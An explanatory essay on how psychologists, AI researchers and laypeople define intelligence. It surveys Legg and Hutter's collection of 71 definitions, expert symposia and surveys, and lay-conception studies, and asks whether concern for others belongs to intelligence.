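# Definitions of Intelligence: What the Collections Contain, and Whether Intelligence Includes Concern for Others

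## What is a definition of intelligence meant to do?

Intelligence is a quality of mind that shows in learning, reasoning, solving problems and coping with new situations. Psychologists have tried to measure it since the early twentieth century, and computer scientists have tried to build it into machines since the 1950s. Neither group has a standard definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, lists some seventy published definitions, most of which mention an ability of some kind. Whether ability is enough is a harder question. On one influential view, a being is intelligent if it is good at reaching its goals, whatever they are. Other authors hold that a person who pursues foolish or harmful goals with great skill still lacks part of intelligence.

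The choice of definition has practical consequences. The computer scientist Pei Wang observes in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that researchers who mean different things by "AI" have little chance of agreeing on how to build it or which tests show progress. Companies and governments now argue about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with a broad range of abilities, will arrive. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whoever defines AGI also determines when someone can announce its arrival. Such an announcement can move company valuations and trigger regulation.

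### Some basic concepts

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. Its environment is everything it interacts with, and a goal is something it tries to bring about. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates these terms with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the environment is the coins and whatever pays out the winnings, and the goal is to win money. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. This wins half the rounds, while guessing "none" or "two" each time wins a quarter. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

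Most goals serve other goals. A student wants to pass an exam to get into medical school, and wants to get into medical school to become a doctor. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The engineer James Albus includes both kinds of goal in his definition, which appears in Legg and Hutter's collection. He says a system succeeds when it achieves subgoals that support its "ultimate goal".

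Philosophers use the term instrumental rationality for skill at choosing effective means to one's goals. It concerns only the means, so a poisoner can be highly rational in this sense. It also differs from success, because a well-chosen act can turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player wins the note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says "yes", but this time the questioner shoots the player, as planned from the start. A player who had missed the pattern might have said "no" and lived, but "yes" was still the more intelligent choice given what the player could know.

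IQ stands for intelligence quotient, and it was originally a quotient. The psychologist William Stern divided a child's mental age, estimated from a test, by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests instead place each score on a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15, so a person with an IQ of 115 scores higher than about 84 percent of the comparison group. An IQ therefore ranks a person against other people. Legg and Hutter note that this works poorly for machines, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the comparison group changes with every advance in technology.

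People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well at arithmetic, completing patterns and most other mental tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a general ability that contributes to all the others, and he introduced the general factor, or *g*, as the statistical factor that reflects it. Some psychologists hold that *g* and intelligence are the same thing. The correlation alone does not establish this, because several distinct but overlapping abilities could also produce it.

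### Four kinds of definition

Definitions serve different purposes, so an objection to one may not apply to another. A dictionary definition describes how people use a word. The American Heritage Dictionary of 2000 defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge," and that entry would be wrong if English speakers did not use the word that way. Wang notes that surveys and statistics can supply this kind of definition.

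A writer can also stipulate what a word will mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of an invented word, "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can object that raimexes are not really rational, because the word has no earlier use. The psychologist Walter Bingham stipulated a meaning in 1937 when he announced that he would use the word "intelligence" for an organism's ability to solve problems that are new to it. A reader may find such a definition inconvenient or misleading, but it is hard to see how it could be false.

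A stipulated definition causes problems when people mistake it for a report. Aguilera Briones argues that most definitions of AGI have this fault. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" sounds like a description, but it doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side gets. Those unstated choices largely determine whether a given system meets the definition.

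Some definitions name a measurement. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." Psychologists had found that people's scores change little when they repeat a test, and that a different test puts the same people in roughly the same order. The tests were clearly measuring something stable, and Boring wanted to discuss it without claiming to know more about it. He regretted that psychologists had not chosen a more technical term, and he expected later observation to extend the definition.

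Boring's definition is reasonable as a provisional starting point, but few people defend this kind of definition as a complete account of a concept. Operationalism, the doctrine that the meaning of a concept lies in the procedures for measuring it, is now commonly thought "an extreme and outmoded position", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One difficulty is that if intelligence is by definition whatever the tests test, nobody can sensibly ask whether the tests miss some of it.

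The remaining kind of definition replaces a vague idea with a more exact one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap named this explication and set it out most fully in a 1950 book on probability. His stock example was "fish". Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, explains that the everyday concept suits fishmongers but did not suit biologists, who replaced it with one that Carnap labelled *piscis*, meaning roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. The new concept excludes whales, which ordinary speech had counted as fish, so it would have been wrong as a report of usage. But it was not a free invention either, since it still covers herring, cod and most of what people had in mind.

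These kinds of definition can overlap. A stipulation may happen to match ordinary use, and a test can stand in for a concept that somebody has explicated on other grounds.

### How to judge an explication

Carnap proposed four criteria, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most cases. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, meaning that scientists can use it to state many general laws. And it should be as simple as the other requirements allow. Zoologists gave up some similarity when they replaced "fish" with *Piscis*, but the new concept was more fruitful because they could say far more about the animals it groups together than about everything that swims.

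Wang applied the criteria to intelligence, and Chen (2026) adopted them in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. To show how a definition can fail the similarity criterion, Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres. This definition could meet every other criterion and still be bad, because nobody uses the word to mean running fast. Wang argues that a definition can be too narrow or too broad. One that excludes normal human beings is about something other than intelligence, and one that depends on human biology or history rules out intelligent animals and machines in advance. A definition broad enough to include a program for sorting lists is trivial.

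Legg and Hutter in effect produced an explication. They took ten definitions by psychologists, picked out the shared features, and arrived at an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then expressed mathematically. This is the best-known goal-achievement definition, meaning one that defines intelligence as the ability to reach goals, whatever those goals are.

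Definitions like theirs do well on exactness. Wang objects to defining intelligence through words such as "wisdom" or "consciousness" unless the author defines those words first, which is no easier than defining intelligence. An author who wants intelligence to include wise goals or care for the common good therefore has to say which goals are wise and whose good is meant. This difficulty is real but not decisive, because Carnap's criteria can conflict, and the most exact definition may leave out something that people had good reason to include. Wang accepts that researchers decide subjectively how much weight to give each criterion.

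Carnap thought we should ask whether an explication is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival. He thought it made no good sense to ask whether it is right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* adds that several explications of one concept can coexist for different purposes. An engineer who needs a research target and a school deciding what to cultivate in children could reasonably choose different definitions of intelligence.

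They might also have had different ideas in mind from the start. Carnap found that in arguments about probability, one side often meant how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, while the other meant how frequently an event occurs in the long run. He thought no broader concept covered both, so the two sides were partly answering different questions. Some disputes about intelligence may well have the same source.

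The philosopher Peter Strawson made a more basic objection, that to replace a concept is "to change the subject" rather than to solve the philosophical problem the concept raised. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once a clearer concept is available. That answer seems right for fish. It fits intelligence less well, because calling someone intelligent is usually praise as well as description, and a definition that makes the description clearer may not settle the disagreement about the praise.

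Aguilera Briones makes a related point using the philosopher W. B. Gallie's view that competent speakers dispute certain concepts without end because those concepts mix description with appraisal. Aguilera Briones finds that intelligence has several of the marks Gallie gave for such concepts, and leaves open whether it has them all. If the comparison holds even in part, further evidence about what people or machines can do will not settle whether concern for others belongs to intelligence. Evidence about how people use the word can still help judge a definition's similarity, and its record in research can help judge its fruitfulness.

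### The range of abilities and the choice of aims

Any definition of intelligence raises two questions that are easy to confuse: how wide a range of abilities it covers, and whether it requires an intelligent being to have any particular aims.

Legg and Hutter compare two chess players purely by range, without considering what Garry Kasparov wants out of life. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, while IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, would be useless without a good deal of human help. The psychologist Cyril Burt also gave intelligence a very wide range, saying that it enters into everything a child says, does or thinks, but he explicitly excluded character, calling intelligence "intellectual and not emotional or moral". Definitions like these are value-neutral, meaning that they place no condition on what the intelligent being wants. A value-inclusive definition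 makes some aims, such as the common good, part of being intelligent.

Some definitions fall in between. George Stoddard, another psychologist, defined intelligence as the ability to undertake activities that have seven characteristics, including difficulty, complexity and "social value". This definition includes a value, but it still describes an ability. A gifted engineer who could design safe bridges but prefers to design slot machines still has that ability.

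The words "narrow" and "broad" add to the confusion, because authors mostly use them to describe how much a definition covers. Boring called his own definition narrow because the ordinary word covers much more, and some psychologists, including Keith Stanovich, use "narrow" for what IQ tests measure. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition "as broad and encompassing as possible", meaning one that takes in as many environments as possible. In what follows, a narrow definition counts only the ability to reach goals, in however many environments. A broad definition also includes something else, such as wisdom, good choice of goals or concern for others. Legg and Hutter's definition is narrow in this sense, even though it covers a wide range of environments.

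### Understanding people, helping them and wanting to help

"Concern for others" also needs a careful definition, because a person can understand what other people feel, be able to help them, or want to help them, and can have any one of these without the others.

A skilled swindler can tell within an hour of meeting a recent widower that the man is lonely and ashamed of it, and he knows what sort of attention would comfort him. He understands the widower well enough to help him, but he has no wish to, and he uses what he knows to get at the man's savings. The widower may also have a devoted friend who wishes him well but says the wrong thing at every visit.

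On a goal-achievement definition, the swindler's insight into people counts towards his intelligence because it helps him get what he wants, and his wanting the savings does not count against him. Adding emotional insight or social skill to the abilities the definition covers makes little difference, because the swindler does well on those too. He would count as less intelligent if the definition also set requirements for his aims. Similarly, if a study found that people with high IQs are better than others at recognising feelings from faces, that would not yet show that they are kinder, since the swindler would do well on that test.

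## What do the collections of definitions contain?

Psychologists have been collecting each other's definitions of intelligence since 1921, so readers can check how often experts' definitions require anything beyond ability. Some compilers wrote to experts and printed the answers, one drafted a statement and sought signatures, and Legg and Hutter gathered definitions that were mostly already in print.

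### The symposia of 1921 and 1986

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium, *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, in which fourteen leading investigators gave their views on what intelligence is, how to measure it and what research should come next. Edward Thorndike took intellect to be the ability to respond well, with "truth or fact" as the standard. S. S. Colvin found it most helpful to treat intelligence as the capacity to learn. Rudolf Pintner thought of it as the ability to adapt to fairly new situations. L. L. Thurstone emphasised the capacity to hold back an instinctive reaction long enough to imagine a better one.

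Lewis Terman, who equated intelligence with abstract thinking, warned against defining it solely as the ability to pass a particular test, two years before Boring proposed a similar definition. In his opening paragraph, he also repeated the complaint that William Stern's definition, "general adaptability to the new problems and conditions of life", gives no guidance for judging the value of different kinds of adaptation. Terman meant intellectual value. He pointed out that people of very low intelligence can balance a bicycle about as well as a genius can.

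None of these five men made good character part of intelligence, but several discussed character. Thorndike guessed that people who sorted behaviour into intellect, character, skill, taste and temperament would agree in about ninety percent of cases. He thought it unwise to spend much time separating intelligence sharply from things like persistence or moral taste. Colvin saw intelligence and character as two things to measure, and wanted psychologists to devise a test of character next. Until they had one, he wrote, they would have solved "only one-half of our problem" of predicting what people achieve.

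Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with twenty-four experts. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, report that learning and adaptation were prominent both times. The new theme in 1986 was metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking. But the experts did not agree on a definition. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, report that the editors needed fifty-five categories or combinations of categories to classify the twenty-four answers, and suspect that expert views had grown further apart since 1921. Some contributors started from the brain and others from motivation and goals. Others held that the demands and values of a person's surroundings help determine which behaviour counts as intelligent.

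### Two group statements

In 1994, the educational psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted a statement on intelligence that 52 researchers signed. It appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*, and she reprinted it with a history in 1997. The signatories called intelligence a very general mental capability to "reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, comprehend complex ideas" and to learn quickly and from experience. They said it is more than book learning or skill at taking tests, and includes "figuring out" what to do. According to *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, experts widely, though not unanimously, agree with this definition.

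Of the 100 researchers who answered Gottfredson's invitation to sign the statement, 48 did not sign. The statement also covered test bias, heredity and differences between groups, so we can't infer much about what researchers thought of the definition from whether they signed.

In a 1996 report published by the American Psychological Association, Ulric Neisser and ten colleagues wrote that people differ in how well they understand complex ideas, adapt to their environment, learn from experience, reason, and overcome obstacles by thinking. Writers often quote this as the association's definition, but the longer passage, which *Intelligence as a Developing Function* reproduces, is more cautious. Neisser and his colleagues added that a person's performance varies with the occasion, the subject and the standard of judgement, and that concepts of intelligence are attempts to "clarify and organize"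 all this. They also noted that two dozen theorists, recently asked for a definition, had given two dozen different ones.

Both statements are lists of abilities. A person could have every ability on either list and use them all to defraud pensioners.

### Legg and Hutter's list

Legg and Hutter collected definitions over several years and invited readers to email them more. The 2007 version of their collection has 71 numbered entries in three groups. The 18 "collective" definitions are the two group statements and 16 entries from dictionaries, encyclopedias and similar reference works. Another 35 definitions come from psychologists, and 18 come from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter.

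The table shows how many of the 71 entries fall under each heading. An entry counts under a heading only if its wording presents that heading's idea as part of intelligence, and it can count under several headings or none.

- Goals or success: goals, ends, objectives, purposes or whatever a person wants to attain; also success, thriving, advancement and doing well.
- Adaptation: adapting, adjusting or responding flexibly to surroundings or situations.
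- Learning: also acquiring knowledge, skill or capacity, profiting from experience, and improving over time.
- Reasoning: also thinking and judgement.
- Social or moral value: the worth of an activity to other people or to a culture.

| Idea | Collective (18) | Psychologists (35) | AI researchers (18) | All (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals or success | 0 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Adaptation | 5 | 7 | 5 | 17 |
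| Learning | 15 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Reasoning | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| Social or moral value | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Two thirds of the AI researchers' entries mention goals or success, compared with a fifth of the psychologists' entries. No AI entry mentions reasoning. The psychologists favour no single idea. Each of the first four ideas appears in seven of their entries, and sixteen entries contain none of the four. Some of those sixteen are very short, such as "cognitive ability", from Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray. Others describe a mechanism, such as Joseph Peterson's, in which the effects of many stimuli come together to produce unified behaviour.

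The most common idea overall depends on which groups of definitions we count. If we leave out the collective definitions, goals come first with 19 of the remaining 53 entries, ahead of adaptation with 12 and learning with 10. If we instead leave out the AI researchers' definitions, goals come last of the four ideas, with 7 of 53.

The totals also depend on the counting rules. Bingham's "ability of an organism to solve new problems" does not count under goals here, though solving a problem is surely a kind of success. If we also count solving or dealing with problems, finding solutions, and gaining profit or advantage, the total under goals rises from 19 to 32, which is still less than half.

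Another reader might sort some entries differently even with the same rules. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), two coders independently sorted definitions of AI by 18 researchers into four types, and at first they agreed on 56 percent. Differences of one or two entries in the table therefore mean little. The gap between 12 of 18 and 7 of 35 is large enough that sorting a few entries differently would not close it.

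### The entries that touch on values

Only six of the 71 entries mention morality, society or culture at all, and psychologists wrote all six.

Burt explicitly excluded morality and emotion from intelligence. Legg and Hutter also quote his remark that testers try to rule out the effects of a child's "zeal, interest, industry, and the like".

Stoddard lists seven marks of an intelligent activity: difficulty, complexity, abstractness, economy, "adaptedness to goal", "social value" and "the emergence of originals" (originality). An intelligent person must also be able to sustain such activities when they demand concentration and "a resistance to emotional forces". His definition requires the activity to have social value, but doesn't require the person to care about the people who benefit.

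Gardner defined an intelligence as the ability to solve problems or create products that are "valued within one or more cultural settings". Some culture must value the result, but any culture will do. In a society that honours successful cattle raiders, the ability to plan a good raid would qualify, even though raids harm the people whose cattle are taken.

Thurstone's entry ends with the capacity to turn a reconsidered impulse into action "to the advantage of the individual as a social animal". The advantage is the individual's, and Thurstone's full 1921 text shows that he meant drive, which even a ruthless man can have. He labelled this component "perseverance", and his example of someone who lacks it is a man with good analytical powers who is "socially quite ineffective" because he never acts on them.

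Anastasi and Sternberg treat culture as the setting in which a person succeeds. Anastasi wrote of the abilities needed for "survival and advancement within a particular culture", which could include a corrupt official's abilities, since corrupt officials can advance in some cultures. In a 2003 interview, Sternberg defined what he calls successful intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life" within one's sociocultural context. His definition is as neutral about aims as any of the AI researchers' definitions.

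The table lists social value for two entries, Stoddard's and Gardner's, but no entry in the collection includes wanting to help others as part of intelligence.

### What experts answer when asked directly

A one-line definition leaves out most of what its author thinks about intelligence. Researchers can learn the rest by surveying everyone about the same list of features.

The best match for Legg and Hutter's list is a survey by Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. They drew ten criteria from that list and other literature, and asked researchers which ones were relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence". Between November 2024 and January 2025 they received 303 complete responses, mostly from academics, in fields including language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and linguistics. Respondents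 most often chose generalization (86 percent), defined as handling new types of data and situations, followed by adaptability and reasoning (83 each), acquiring knowledge (79), solving problems (74), planning (70) and perception (63). Goal achievement ranked eighth, at 55 percent, above only interaction with an environment (45) and having a physical embodiment (23).

These answers look quite different from the AI column of the table, where goals dominate and reasoning is missing. The wording may be part of the reason. Højer and colleagues described goal achievement as accomplishing defined objectives and "optimizing for specific tasks", which sounds narrower than what Legg and Hutter meant. The respondents were also a broader group, though the choice of criteria hardly varied between fields. But the simplest explanation is that people who define intelligence as reaching goals also think it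 involves reasoning, and didn't feel the need to say so.

An author who left concern for others out of a definition may also never have considered it. The survey does not settle this, because none of its ten criteria was social or moral. Respondents could add whatever they thought was missing, and 35 of the 303 did. Højer and colleagues report that social and emotional traits stood out among these additions, though the phrase could mean skill with people as easily as kindness. The small number of additions does not show that the other respondents rejected such traits, because the survey did not offer them as a choice.

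Earlier surveys concentrated on experts in testing. In *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*, Snyderman and Rothman found that experts thought the tests adequately measured most of the important elements of intelligence. They approached 1,020 people in 1984, and 661 (65 percent) took part. Rindermann, Coyle and Becker (2013), in *Expert Survey*, ran a similar survey by email. They reached 1,237 people, of whom 228 (18 percent) took part and only 70 finished the questionnaire. The elements they asked about included reasoning, abstract thinking, solving problems and understanding. The participants split 54 to 46 on whether "cognitive ability" and "intelligence" mean different things, but with such a low response rate, this is a rough indication at best.

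Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis ran a survey to find common ground between human and machine intelligence and to help create "a unified message on the goal and definition of AI". It began with an open invitation to "a cross sector of professionals", which the research site CPS-VO posted as *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*. Open recruitment brings in people whom a symposium of famous names would miss, but those who respond already care about definitions.

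### From 71 definitions to one

Legg and Hutter found three common features in their collection. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, it has to do with how far the agent succeeds or profits in pursuing a goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different objectives and environments. They combine these features to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

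Few entries state all of this. Only five explicitly mention a range of environments or tasks. One of the five is Legg and Hutter's own definition, number eight among those by AI researchers, which is also one of the 19 entries that mention goals or success. David Fogel's 1995 definition, about adaptive behaviour "to meet goals in a range of environments", is nearly the same as theirs and came twelve years earlier.

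The companion paper, *Universal Intelligence*, makes the argument more carefully. There Legg and Hutter work from only ten definitions, which in their view take a similar perspective. By the table's rules, five of the ten mention adaptation and only three mention goals or success. Neither Stoddard's nor Gardner's definition is among the ten.

Legg and Hutter answer that the missing features are implicit. A definition in terms of adapting or profiting implies a goal, because it presupposes something that counts as doing well. Likewise, a definition based on goals covers learning, planning and reasoning without naming them, because they help an agent reach its goals in unfamiliar surroundings. The second argument is convincing, since an agent that couldn't learn would do badly in most environments, so learning doesn't need to be a separate requirement.

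The argument does not work for social value, the sixth mark in Stoddard's definition. Learning is useful whatever the agent's goals are, but producing something of value to others is useful only if the agent's goals require it. Legg and Hutter observe, in discussing Anastasi's definition, that culture is part of the agent's environment. That is enough to cover Anastasi's definition, which requires only survival and advancement. But it turns Stoddard's requirement into a fact about the environment, which a clever agent can satisfy or get around as suits its goals. Legg and Hutter's final definition does not mention social value.

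Others have drawn a different common core from much the same material. Sternberg's *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (2019) starts from the claim that almost all definitions agree on adaptation to the environment. *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* makes the same case from the 1921 and 1986 symposia and the statement with 52 signatories. Where a contributor to the 1921 symposium mentioned learning or abstract thinking instead, it treats these abilities as serving adaptation. Legg and Hutter argue in the same way for a different core, and the table supports the two about equally well, with 17 entries for adaptation and 19 for Legg and Hutter's choice.

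The choice between these two cores affects whether intelligence depends on a being's aims. Sternberg imagines people who do well on intelligence tests but constantly start wars, hastening their own end and their descendants'. They may be very good at achieving their goals, if they want to win those wars, but on his reading of adaptation they are not acting intelligently. This reading puts a condition on what an intelligent being does with its abilities, though the condition is survival, which is very different from concern for others.

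The list is also limited as evidence because dictionary makers borrow from one another, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge. The American Heritage Dictionary defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", and the Compact Oxford defines it as the ability to "acquire and apply knowledge and skills". Wikipedia's entry from October 2006 follows the statement with 52 signatories almost word for word up to "think abstractly". The fifteen mentions of learning in the collective definitions therefore represent far fewer than fifteen independent opinions.

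Many of the quotations are second-hand or trimmed. Nine of the psychologists' entries come from the 1921 symposium by way of a handbook that Sternberg edited in 2000. Thurstone's entry omits his opening words, in which he said he was describing intelligence "as judged in every-day life", and the word "volitional", which shows that the last component is a matter of will. When he summarised his definition two pages later, he left out the reference to the social animal. Boring's entry, "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests", is a paraphrase of what he wrote. The American Psychological Association's entry stops just before the explanation of how unsettled the matter is.

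Nobody chose the definitions by sampling, either. Thorndike, who opened the 1921 symposium, is missing from the list, although his definition, with its standard of truth, would have been one of the more distinctive entries. The list takes Sternberg's definition from a 2003 interview. For Cambridge Blog's *can we define intelligence* (2016), he gave a definition that involves thinking "analytically, creatively, practically, and wisely" in order to learn from experience and to adapt to, change or choose one's surroundings. A compiler who used that definition instead would have added wisdom to the list and removed one definition about getting what you want. Thurstone, too, had modified his definitions from time to time, as he remarked in *The Nature of General Intelligence and Ability*.

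Finally, Legg and Hutter already had a theory when the collection appeared. They had published their formula for measuring intelligence in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* in 2006. They trace their work to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to learn and act optimally across a very large class of environments, and their measure derives from a ranking of agents in which AIXI comes first. This doesn't make the definition wrong, since scientists often find a formula first and the motivation afterwards. But they did not arrive at the definition from the list in the way the order of presentation suggests, and people who already think of intelligence as maximising success will tend to find success implicit in what others write.

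Legg and Hutter write that it is difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively the correct one, though some are "more concise, precise and general than others", and they do not claim that the list proves theirs right. Carnap would have defended an explication in the same way. This defence makes most of the faults in the list less serious, because a definition that captures two thirds of the AI entries and a fair number of the psychologists' is close enough to what people meant for many purposes. The 2025 *NSF Workshop Report* on intelligent behaviour in animals likewise reprints several entries from the list without promoting any one of them, and adopts Legg and Hutter's definition "for the sake of coherence".

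## What do people outside the field call intelligent?

Most people who call their children, colleagues or candidates for office "intelligent" have never read a definition of the word. Psychologists call a person's everyday understanding of intelligence an implicit theory. A plainer name is a lay conception.

### Describing an ideally intelligent person

Robert Sternberg, Barbara Conway, Jerry Ketron and Morty Bernstein published the best-known study of lay conceptions in 1981. They asked people who were waiting for trains, entering a supermarket or studying in a college library to list behaviours typical of "intelligence", "academic intelligence", "everyday intelligence" or "unintelligence" (Sternberg, 1980, *People's Conceptions of Intelligence*). *An Investigation of the Content and Context of Social Intelligence* (Mauthe, 1989) reports that 186 people took part and named 170 characteristics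 of the three kinds of intelligence. The team chose 98 of these and asked 122 laypeople and 140 experts to rate, on a nine-point scale, how characteristic each was of an ideally intelligent person.

They then ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. If people who rated "converses well" highly also tended to rate "is verbally fluent" highly, the two items go into the same group, or factor. The researchers then look at the items in each factor and choose a name for it.

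For "intelligence", the laypeople's ratings produced three factors: practical problem-solving ability, verbal ability and social competence. The experts' factors were similar, except that their third was practical intelligence, which included working out how to achieve goals. For "everyday intelligence", the laypeople's factors were practical problem-solving ability, social competence, character, and interest in learning and culture. The experts' factors were practical problem-solving ability, practical adaptive behaviour and social competence.

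Mauthe lists twelve items under social competence. An ideally intelligent person accepts others for what they are, admits mistakes, has a social conscience, is sensitive to other people's needs and desires, and is frank and honest. They are also on time for appointments, think before speaking and acting, and avoid snap judgements. The other four items are curiosity, interest in the world at large, interest in the immediate environment, and skill at judging which information is relevant to a problem.

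A swindler who preys on a lonely widower would do well on much of this list. He knows what the widower needs, thinks before he speaks, and is presumably on time. But he has no social conscience and isn't honest with others. At least those two items concern moral character, and laypeople proposed them when asked about intelligence. None of the 71 definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection includes moral character.

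This doesn't show that laypeople think a dishonest person can't be intelligent. The factor analysis shows that people rated these items alike, not that they rated them highly. The wording of the question may also have encouraged people to add virtues, since people tend to imagine an ideal person of any kind as a good one. The list even includes punctuality, though hardly anyone would call a brilliant mathematician less intelligent for always being late.

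Ulric Neisser suggested that people judge intelligence by comparing a person with a prototype, an imagined typical case. Prototypes include features that are common but not necessary. Most people's idea of a typical bird includes flying, but they know that a penguin is a bird. Similarly, their idea of a typical intelligent person could include a social conscience, even if they don't think intelligence requires one.

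### The effect of adding the word "wise"

English speakers have another word, "wise", for someone who uses a good mind well. Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, tested how far people's ideas of the three qualities overlap. He first asked professors of art, business, philosophy and physics to list behaviours typical of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person in their field. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, did the same for people in general. Only 17 percent of the professors replied, but each group produced more than a hundred behaviours.

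He then sent each group's list to a larger sample from the same group. Between 65 and 85 professors in each field replied, along with 30 laypeople. They rated how characteristic each behaviour was of an intelligent person, a creative person and a wise person.

The table shows the correlations between these ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings for two qualities rose and fell together perfectly across behaviours, and 0 would mean that they had no such relation. A negative correlation means that behaviours typical of one quality tended to be untypical of the other.

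| Raters | Intelligence and wisdom | Intelligence and creativity | Creativity and wisdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art professors | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Business professors | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Philosophy professors | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Physics professors | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Laypeople | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Everyone except the philosophers saw intelligence as closer to wisdom than to creativity. Laypeople saw a large overlap between intelligence and wisdom, but the individual behaviours seem to give weaker support for including wisdom in the definition of intelligence.

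Sternberg took the 40 behaviours that laypeople had rated most characteristic of each quality and had 40 Yale students group those likely to occur together in a person. He prints 38 of the 40 behaviours for intelligence, and none is explicitly about caring for other people. The closest is listening to all sides of an issue. The list for wisdom includes "displays concern for others", as well as being fair and a good listener.

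He sees a match between the 1981 social competence factor and a cluster of intelligent behaviours that he calls "intellectual balance and integration". The match is hard to accept, because the cluster includes grasping abstract ideas, integrating information and reading between the lines, and a person could do all of that without a social conscience.

So the 1981 respondents may have included social conscience in intelligence partly because they weren't offered the word "wise". The 1985 method may also have exaggerated the difference, since people who rate three words side by side may look for ways to tell them apart. Either way, English speakers who were given both words put concern for others mainly under wisdom.

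In another experiment, thirty New Haven adults described themselves on the same behaviours and took four tests. Those who more closely resembled the ideal intelligent person tended to score higher on a nonverbal intelligence test (a correlation of 0.48). Resemblance to the ideal wise person was unrelated to that test (−0.01) but correlated with scores on two tests of social intelligence (0.38 and 0.46). Resemblance to the intelligent ideal correlated with one of those social tests (0.43) but not the other (−0.06). These are rough figures from a small group, but they fit the idea that laypeople have two overlapping ideals in mind.

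### Teachers, children and age

P. S. Fry asked teachers the same kind of question in 1984. Mauthe reports that 248 teachers in four Canadian and four American cities listed and rated the characteristics of intelligent pupils. Their ratings formed a cognitive, a verbal and a social factor. The social factor included being sensitive to others' needs, fair, friendly and helpful. It also included respecting law and order and the judgement of adults, being "diligent and anxious to please", and being very popular.

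Some of these traits are kind, but the list mostly describes a child who is easy to teach. It includes respect for the judgement of elders, on which Galileo would have scored poorly despite his intelligence. A teacher who sees thirty pupils a day may struggle to separate a child's cleverness from how pleasant the child is to have in class, and a survey of teachers' opinions will reflect both.

Fry then asked another 300 teachers to rate how characteristic each item was of an ideally intelligent student at the level they taught. Elementary teachers gave more weight to the social and verbal items, and college and university teachers gave more to the cognitive ones. Across all the teachers, the cognitive items accounted for 38 percent of the variation in overall ratings, the social items for 16 percent and the verbal items for 7 percent.

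Children's views seem to shift in a similar direction with age. Steven Yussen and Paul Kane interviewed pupils in the first, third and sixth grades and found that the younger ones linked intelligence more with social behaviour, while the older ones linked it with academic knowledge. Cynthia Berg and Sternberg found that views of intelligence also depend on the age of the person being described. When adults described exceptionally intelligent people of 30, 50 and 70, social competence was among the three main factors only for the 50-year-old.

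### Kindness and effectiveness

"Social competence" can mean treating people well or handling them skillfully. In a 1983 study, Martin Ford and Irene Miura looked at how people divide up the concept. They asked 99 university students to describe the most socially competent person they could think of, and condensed the descriptions into 20 characteristics. Another 44 students then grouped the characteristics that seemed to belong together.

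The students separated kindness from effectiveness. One group, which Ford and Miura called prosocial skills, included responding to others' needs, being genuinely interested in them and supporting them emotionally. "Prosocial" describes motives or behaviour meant to benefit others. Another group, social-instrumental skills, included knowing how to get things done, communicating well, setting goals and leading. The other two groups were social ease (such as being easy to be around) and self-efficacy (such as having a good self-concept).

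Our swindler has most of the social-instrumental skills but only imitates the prosocial ones, though convincingly. The students evidently told the two kinds of skill apart easily, and they included both in their picture of a socially competent person. But they were asked about social competence, not intelligence, so we can't tell from their answers whether an unkind person is less intelligent.

Mauthe asked 40 men in a prison in Lethbridge, Alberta, where he taught personal development, to rate how important the same 20 characteristics were in a close friend, a teacher and a person in a conflict. He found support for both the prosocial and the social-instrumental groups of characteristics. The men rated the characteristics highest for a teacher, ahead of a friend, which suggests that what people want from someone's social intelligence depends on that person's role.

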